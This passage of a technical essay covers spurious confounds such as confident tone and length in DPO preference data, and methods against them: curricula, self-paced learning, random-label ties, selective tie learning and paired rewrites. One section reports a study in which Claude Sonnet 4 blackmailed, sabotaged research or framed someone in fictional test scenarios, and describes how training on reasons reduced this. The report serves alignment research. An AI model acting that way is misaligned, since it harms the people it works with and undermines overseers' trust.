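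Gradient starvation doesn't require a curriculum, since the proof concerns the solution after training on all the data. In the linear model of Moya and colleagues, the order of the pairs may not matter. The DPO loss there is convex, so training can't get stuck in a worse local minimum. If training continues to convergence on all the pairs, it reaches the same solution whichever pairs came first.

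But a curriculum may stop early or never return to earlier pairs. Suppose honesty favours the chosen response by 1 in every pair, while tone favours it by 3 in 90% of pairs and the rejected response by 3 in the other 10%. The table shows the weights after 20 units of DPO training in the linear model, with $\beta = 1$.

| Order of training | Honesty weight | Tone weight | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
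| Random | 2.2 | 0.4 | 100% |
| Easy pairs for half the time, then all pairs | 1.6 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Easy pairs, then counterexamples | 1.2 | −0.5 | 10% |
| The same, with a step size that falls steadily to zero | 0.7 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Counterexamples, then easy pairs | 1.0 | 1.4 | 90% |
| Either order, with a new reference between stages | 0.8 | 0.7 | 90% |

Returning to all the pairs nearly erases the effect of the easy start on tone. If the counterexamples come last and get a full share of training, the shortcut reverses, and the model prefers an unsure tone so strongly that it ranks the easy pairs wrongly. The last pairs can therefore affect the model more than the first, though the reversal would usually be milder with real buckets, which are less uniform.

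Putting easy pairs first favours tone when the step size falls during training, as it commonly does. With a linear decline to zero, the final tenth of the steps accounts for only 1% of the summed step size. The counterexamples come late, so although DPO's gradient gives them large weights, the steps are too small for the model to learn much from them.

A new reference model resets all the implicit margins to zero, so a counterexample that the model ranks badly loses its extra weight. In the linear model, each stage then adds a change that depends only on that stage's pairs, so reversing the stages gives the same final parameters. Splitting the data is still harmful, because learning tone within each stage weakens the gradient for learning honesty.

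The convexity argument doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning against a sequence of reward models for different users, starting each stage from the previous stage's policy. Running the same stages in random order gave worse results throughout. This shows that the order of stages can affect what a network learns, but the experiment wasn't about spurious features.

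### When the ratings also supply the labels

Pang and colleagues sort UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings, which also determine the labels. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on the easier pairs, then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5.

Sorting alone gave better results than random order, and the switch improved them further. On AlpacaEval, a Llama model trained with MixDPO won 36.7% of comparisons, against 16.8% for ordinary DPO. After correction for length, the figures were 14.4% and 9.4%. Pang and colleagues take the corrected gain as evidence that fine-tuning counteracts excessive length. But the correction cut the lead from 20 points to five, so longer answers probably explain much of the raw improvement. A Mistral model's lead did not shrink after correction, going from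 about two points to 2.5.

When the scorer assigns the labels, a curriculum ends with close pairs rather than counterexamples that have negative margins. In the earlier example with a dominant tone confound, the chosen response would still have the favoured tone in about 72% of the last third of pairs, so those pairs would do little to reverse a preference for that tone. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses can teach the model to produce a hedged answer, but doesn't directly teach it to reject a confident false one.

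*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) describes a similar method for image generators. Training starts with pairs of images that are far apart in a reward model's ranking and never uses pairs below a minimum gap. The stated purpose is to avoid fitting noise or the reward model's biases. A minimum gap makes sense for random noise, but a strong bias can produce large gaps, and training would use those pairs first.

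### Self-paced learning

In self-paced learning, the model's own loss determines which examples count as easy. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes a version that gives every example a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 and alternates between updating the weights and the model. In its simplest form, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,v}\;\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i(\theta) - \lambda\sum_i v_i.$$

For a fixed model, the best choice is to include only examples whose loss is below $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ during training admits harder examples.

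With DPO, this could keep counterexamples out of training for a long time. In the two-pair example used for reweighting, a threshold of 1 admits the easy pair, with a loss of 0.08, but not the counterexample, with a loss of 1.70. If training on easy pairs then doubles tone's contribution to the implicit reward, the counterexample's loss rises to 3.5. A fixed schedule would eventually include the counterexample, but here its loss rises further above the threshold as the model becomes more biased.

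*What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* (2015) interprets such methods as building in prior beliefs about losses, including that some examples are outliers not worth learning. In preference data, those outliers could include correctly labelled counterexamples. The paper also argues that suitable priors can help training avoid poor local solutions in non-convex problems.

*Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) used a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in which the type of image corruption was tied to the object class. A network trained without labels learned faster on images that fitted this correlation than on those that contradicted it. The paper describes the same pattern in classifiers trained with biased labels. These results support the concern about which examples enter first, because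 a loss threshold would tend to admit the images that fit the correlation before the others. The experiment measured learning speed under ordinary sampling, so it doesn't show whether introducing the contradicting images later could undo the network's reliance on the correlation.

### Starting with hard pairs or small confounds

Reversing the order, so that the counterexamples come first, leaves the largest tone weight in the table, because the model spends the remaining 90% of training on pairs that reward tone. Hard-first training also puts many of the mislabeled pairs at the start, before the model has learned enough to discount them. Mixing counterexamples into every stage would make more sense.

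Another option is to sort pairs by the size of the confound, starting with those whose responses sound equally confident. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) found that easy-first training sped up learning in every setting it tested. It draws an analogy with infants, who see an object with less clutter around it once they can grasp it, which makes the object easier to learn about. By that standard, a pair is easy when its responses differ in little besides honesty, whereas a large margin may mean that the confound is large.

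In the linear model, 10 units of training on tone-matched pairs followed by 10 on the mixture in the table give honesty a weight of 2.7, up from 2.2 with the mixture alone. Tone's weight still ends at 0.4, because the later pairs reward tone as much as before. Keeping the matched pairs in the data until the end would limit it more. The developer would also have to measure tone separately from the margin, since a small margin can mean either that the responses sound alike or that honesty and tone favor different responses.

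## Building pairs in which the confound cannot predict the label

Filters, weights and curricula can use only the pairs already in a dataset. If the chosen response sounds confident in nearly all of them, hardly any can teach the model that tone doesn't matter. Drawing responses from more generators dilutes some habits, but not those that stronger models share. A developer who knows the confound can also write new pairs in which it doesn't predict the label.

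### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in the confound, and a coin flip decides which one counts as chosen. Ties enter the ordinary DPO loss like any other pair, so the training code stays the same.

Random labels look like noise, but they have a systematic effect. Suppose the confound is length, and the model already gives the longer response in a tie an implicit reward 2 points higher. DPO weights the tie by 0.12 if the coin flip chose the longer response and by 0.88 if it chose the shorter one. Over many ties, the pushes towards the shorter response win until the model scores both equally. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie with margin $m$ is

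$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2 in either direction. Ties therefore add curvature to the loss along the length direction, meaning that the loss rises more steeply as length's weight moves away from zero. They add none along the honesty direction, because the two responses are equally honest and honesty's weight can't affect the margin.

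The labels have to be random. If the shorter response always won, the model would learn to prefer short responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models learned to penalise lists in a similar way, after training on pairs in which the list always lost.

In the linear model, let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, $\lambda_0$ the average squared length difference in those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ the same quantity in the ties. Adding the ties shrinks length's weight to at most

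$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its former size. If 30% of the data are ties, and their length differences are three times as large as those in ordinary pairs, this is $0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 \times 9)$, or about 0.21.

Adding these ties to the earlier dataset, where honesty got a weight of 0.13 and length 0.53, would cut length's weight to 0.09 and raise honesty's to 0.36. Honesty would get 0.40 if length weren't a feature at all, so the ties restore most of the weight that honesty had lost to length. But if the length differences in the ties were no larger than in the ordinary pairs, length would keep a weight of 0.34 and honesty would get 0.23.

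With DPO, ties can't remove a preference that the reference model already has. The implicit reward measures change from the reference, so equal implicit rewards mean that training hasn't altered the model's relative preference between the two responses, and a model that started overconfident would stay overconfident. A reward model has no reference, so ties push its preference itself towards zero.

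### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues first tested ties on the small neural network whose accuracy under reversed correlations had stayed near 25% no matter how much ordinary data they added. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, its accuracy rose to about 70%.

They then fine-tuned a small Llama model with DPO to choose between two hotels described in text. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. Other features, such as building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees, did not affect which was better, but the better hotel in the training pairs nearly always looked more impressive on them. To make a tie, the researchers took two hotels of almost equal quality and gave all the impressive features to one, chosen at random, and all the unimpressive ones to the other. The table shows how often the model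 picked the better hotel.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties, features assigned at random | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With 30% ties, features still following quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

The first ties added to the data raised accuracy the most. In a separate comparison over five runs, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64.1% to about 75.5% when ties made up a tenth of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up half.

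A model that had stopped using the surface features should score about the same in all three columns, but the model trained with random ties did worst when the features were uninformative. Ties clearly made it more robust, but they may not have fully removed its reliance on those features.

### Choosing ties by their margins

Training on ties takes computation, so *Selective Tie Learning* uses only some of them. The method first trains a model on the ordinary pairs alone and computes that model's implicit margin on every tie in a pool. It keeps the ties with the largest absolute margins, then trains a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

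A tie with a margin of zero has no effect on average, because the two possible labels push equally hard in opposite directions. A large margin helps in two ways: the tie pushes harder, and its surface features are more likely to be those that the model relies on. The paper proves that the expected reduction in reliance, for a single tie given a small weight, is proportional to

$$m \tanh(m/2).$$

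A tie with a margin of 2 should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. The proof assumes that the model is log-linear and that the differences between tied responses are normally distributed, with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary data.

Ties reverse what a large margin means for selection. In the earlier example with a dominant tone confound, keeping the ordinary pairs with the largest margins selected mainly for tone. In a tie, the two responses are equally honest, so the whole margin comes from the confound, and sorting ties by margin finds the pairs in which the model's mistake is largest.

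The paper tested the method with a small Llama model on two tasks. One was a new version of the hotel task. The other used pairs of safe and unsafe responses from a public safety dataset, into which the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis, usually more in the safe response. For this task, they made each tie by pairing a safe response with a copy that had the emojis removed. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. "Squared margin" in the table is the average on held-out ties, so zero would mean the confound has no effect on the model's margin.

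| Measure | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, no correlation | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, squared margin | 27.4 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Emojis, no correlation | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis, squared margin | 20.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

On both tasks, a selected quarter of the ties gave most of the benefit of the full pool. With the emoji correlation reversed, accuracy was 68.4% for the selected ties and 59.3% for random ones. Selected ties also did better in a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B, which scored 12.7% on reversed hotels without ties, 27.2% with 500 random ties and 62.6% with 500 selected ones.

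Correcting the confound can lower accuracy on pairs where it still predicts the label. With all the ties included, the Llama model's accuracy on emoji pairs like those in training fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, though its accuracy on the corresponding hotel pairs didn't fall.

Starting the second run from the already biased model worked less well once there were many ties. With the full pool, this model's accuracy on uncorrelated hotels rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but its average squared margin also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. The model was reacting more strongly to the irrelevant features, which a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed.

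Selecting ties by margin also has a risk that the experiments couldn't reveal, because their edits were exact. If a rewrite accidentally makes one response better, the model may score it much higher, and the method will select that faulty tie first. Random labels would then teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. Suppose these accidents add a quality difference with a standard deviation of 0.5. They account for only 3% of the variance in the margins if the confound contributes a standard deviation of 3, but half if it contributes 0.5. Selecting ties by margin is therefore safest when the confound is dominant, which is also when selecting ordinary pairs by margin does the most damage.

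### Equal content, equal length

A developer can also change an ordinary pair so that the confound no longer separates its responses. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, did this for length by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses in 50,000 pairs where the preferred response was longer. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the content, for example by adding or deleting filler, while others changed the content but kept the length, for example by removing details.

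They used the first kind to diagnose a reward model. If the model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B, but prefers B once A is cut to B's length with the same content, the original preference was probably due to length. For 47% of the pairs, more than half of such rewrites reversed the reward model's choice.

For those pairs, Kim and colleagues trained reward models to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to a version of the same length with worse content. The two responses in each pair are about equally long, so neither kind of pair teaches that short responses are better. But the label on the first kind comes from the reward model's own scores after the edit. If the rewrite damaged A, or the reward model scored B higher without good reason, the label is wrong.

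The results for the reward model are weak. On human votes where people had preferred a much shorter response, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. A reward model that had lost its preference for length and was now guessing would score about the same.

The language models trained with these reward models are better evidence. After correction for length, the language model won 19.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the original reward model and 37.2% with the retrained one, and the retrained one led to answers little more than half as long. A competing method produced equally short answers but won only 12.2%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. The retrained reward model must have kept some useful information that RewardBench hardly measures, perhaps from the pairs with degraded content.

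### Pairs for honesty

The same principles apply to the question about Adam Kalai's dissertation, assuming the model in training doesn't know the title. A developer could write short and long versions of both an admission of ignorance and a false answer, then pair each admission with each false answer. The admission is labeled the better response in all four pairs. It is longer in one, shorter in another and equally long in the other two, so length can't predict the label.

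The admission of ignorance can still predict the label, since every chosen response says in some form that the model doesn't know. The data therefore also need questions that the model can answer, with the plain answer as the chosen response and a false claim of ignorance as the rejected one. These pairs serve the same purpose as the matched harmless requests in refusal training. To build them, the developer has to find out what the model knows, for instance by asking it each question several times in neutral terms. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, "I don't know" is the chosen response in half of them, and the model can predict the label only by using what it knows.

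Pairs of equally good responses can keep the stock phrase from predicting the label. "I don't know the title" and "I can't recall what it was called" admit the same thing, so the preferred one can be chosen at random.

Ties for length are harder to make, because a longer admission is more helpful if it suggests where to look and more tedious if it repeats itself. Two false answers of different lengths aren't equally dishonest either, because three paragraphs about an invented thesis contain more falsehoods than one sentence. The best available ties may be honest answers that present the same facts in different formats. Moya and colleagues' simulations suggest that such near-ties still work if the responses differ much more in the confound than in quality.

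### When tone is part of the target

A developer teaching calibrated uncertainty can't treat a confident correct answer and a hedged correct one as a tie. Suppose one response says "The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud", and the other says "I think it's Ngerulmud, but I'm not certain". Both are accurate, so they would tie if the developer cared only about accuracy. For calibration, the better response depends on how often the model is right about such questions.

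Suppose the first response conveys 95% confidence and the second 60%. If the model is right 60% of the time, the Brier score, again negated, averages −0.36 for the confident tone and −0.24 for the hedged one. If it is right 95% of the time, the averages are −0.05 and −0.17. The two tones score equally only when the model is right 77.5% of the time, halfway between the two stated confidences. Random labels on all such pairs would teach the model that its choice of tone never matters, and DPO would leave its confidence close to the reference model's.

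Labelling each pair by whether the answer is correct doesn't work either. If the confident version wins when the answer is right and the hedged one wins when it is wrong, then on questions the model gets right 60% of the time, the confident version wins 60% of the pairs and the model learns to prefer it. The labels record only which response did better, so they omit that the confident tone improves the Brier score by 0.16 when the answer is right but worsens it by 0.54 when the answer is wrong.

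A better method is to sample many answers to similar questions, measure the model's accuracy on them, and let that accuracy set the label.

| Model's accuracy on such questions | First response | Second response | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | "It's Ngerulmud." | "I think it's Ngerulmud, but I'm not certain." | First |
| 60% | "It's Ngerulmud." | "I think it's Ngerulmud, but I'm not certain." | Second |
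| Any | "Ngerulmud. I'm 60% sure." | "It might be Ngerulmud, I'd say, with about 60% confidence." | Random |

If the first two kinds are equally common, each tone wins half the time, and only the model's own reliability predicts which one wins. The third kind is nearly a tie because both responses state the same confidence and differ only in manner, though readers may still trust the brisker one more.

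### Teaching the reason for a behaviour

Another way to make a surface pattern less useful is to train on responses that explain why a behaviour is right. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional scenarios where the model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, it did so 22% of the time.

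They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios, using a judge model to keep only the responses that resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15%, even though every example showed the right action in a setting much like the test. Filtering by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. They think this was probably because that model was a poor judge of such situations.

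Next they sampled responses with extra instructions about ethics and transparency, and removed those instructions before training. The actions in the training data were still correct, but the responses discussed the values at stake more often. The rate fell to about 3%. This resembles the result for refusals, where training on reasons without the stock apology reduced over-refusal.

A third dataset also changed the situation, to one in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice guided by its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. With only three million tokens, it improved the test results as much as the second dataset had, and it gave the best results on a broader audit of misbehaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

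A model trained only on correct actions may learn to recognise the test scenario instead of the principle. Results from later models are consistent with this explanation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

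The evidence for training on reasons rather than surface behaviour is indirect. These experiments used single responses rather than preference pairs and did not isolate a particular confound. The extra instructions may also have improved the responses in other ways. For calibrated uncertainty, a comparable response would explain the doubt: "I think it's Ngerulmud, but the capital used to be Koror and I may be mixing them up." That sentence is harder to attach to every answer than "I'm not certain", but a general statement about the importance of honesty could easily become another stock phrase.

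### Unknown confounds and imperfect edits

To make a tie for a confound, a developer normally has to know what the confound is. Moya and colleagues suggest listing likely confounds, such as verbosity and formatting, and making ties for each. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) make ties without identifying the confound, by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. For example, two answers about Palau are equally useless as replies to a question about cooking pasta, whatever their length or tone. They also add pairs in which a language model has improved or damaged one aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy, and keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

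The developer then needs a language model that can identify and edit the intended property instead of the confound. This is feasible for factual accuracy but much harder for honesty, which depends on what the model believes. *Selective Tie Learning* also points out that when an earlier method borrows responses from other prompts, those responses usually differ in content as well as style. Training on them as ties may therefore weaken the model's use of the intended property too. A neural network might also learn to ignore tone only when an answer is off topic.

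A language model that rewrites one feature often changes others too, which is a problem for every method here. Making a tie from two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues do when they test scorers, should cancel some of these changes.

The hotel and emoji experiments avoided the problem because a program changed only the irrelevant features. Neither task involved a confident tone. For tone, a developer could ask people to compare a sample of the proposed ties, but they might favour the confident version because of the same bias the ties are meant to correct. Giving them the right answers should help, since hedges barely affected human judges who had a reference answer.
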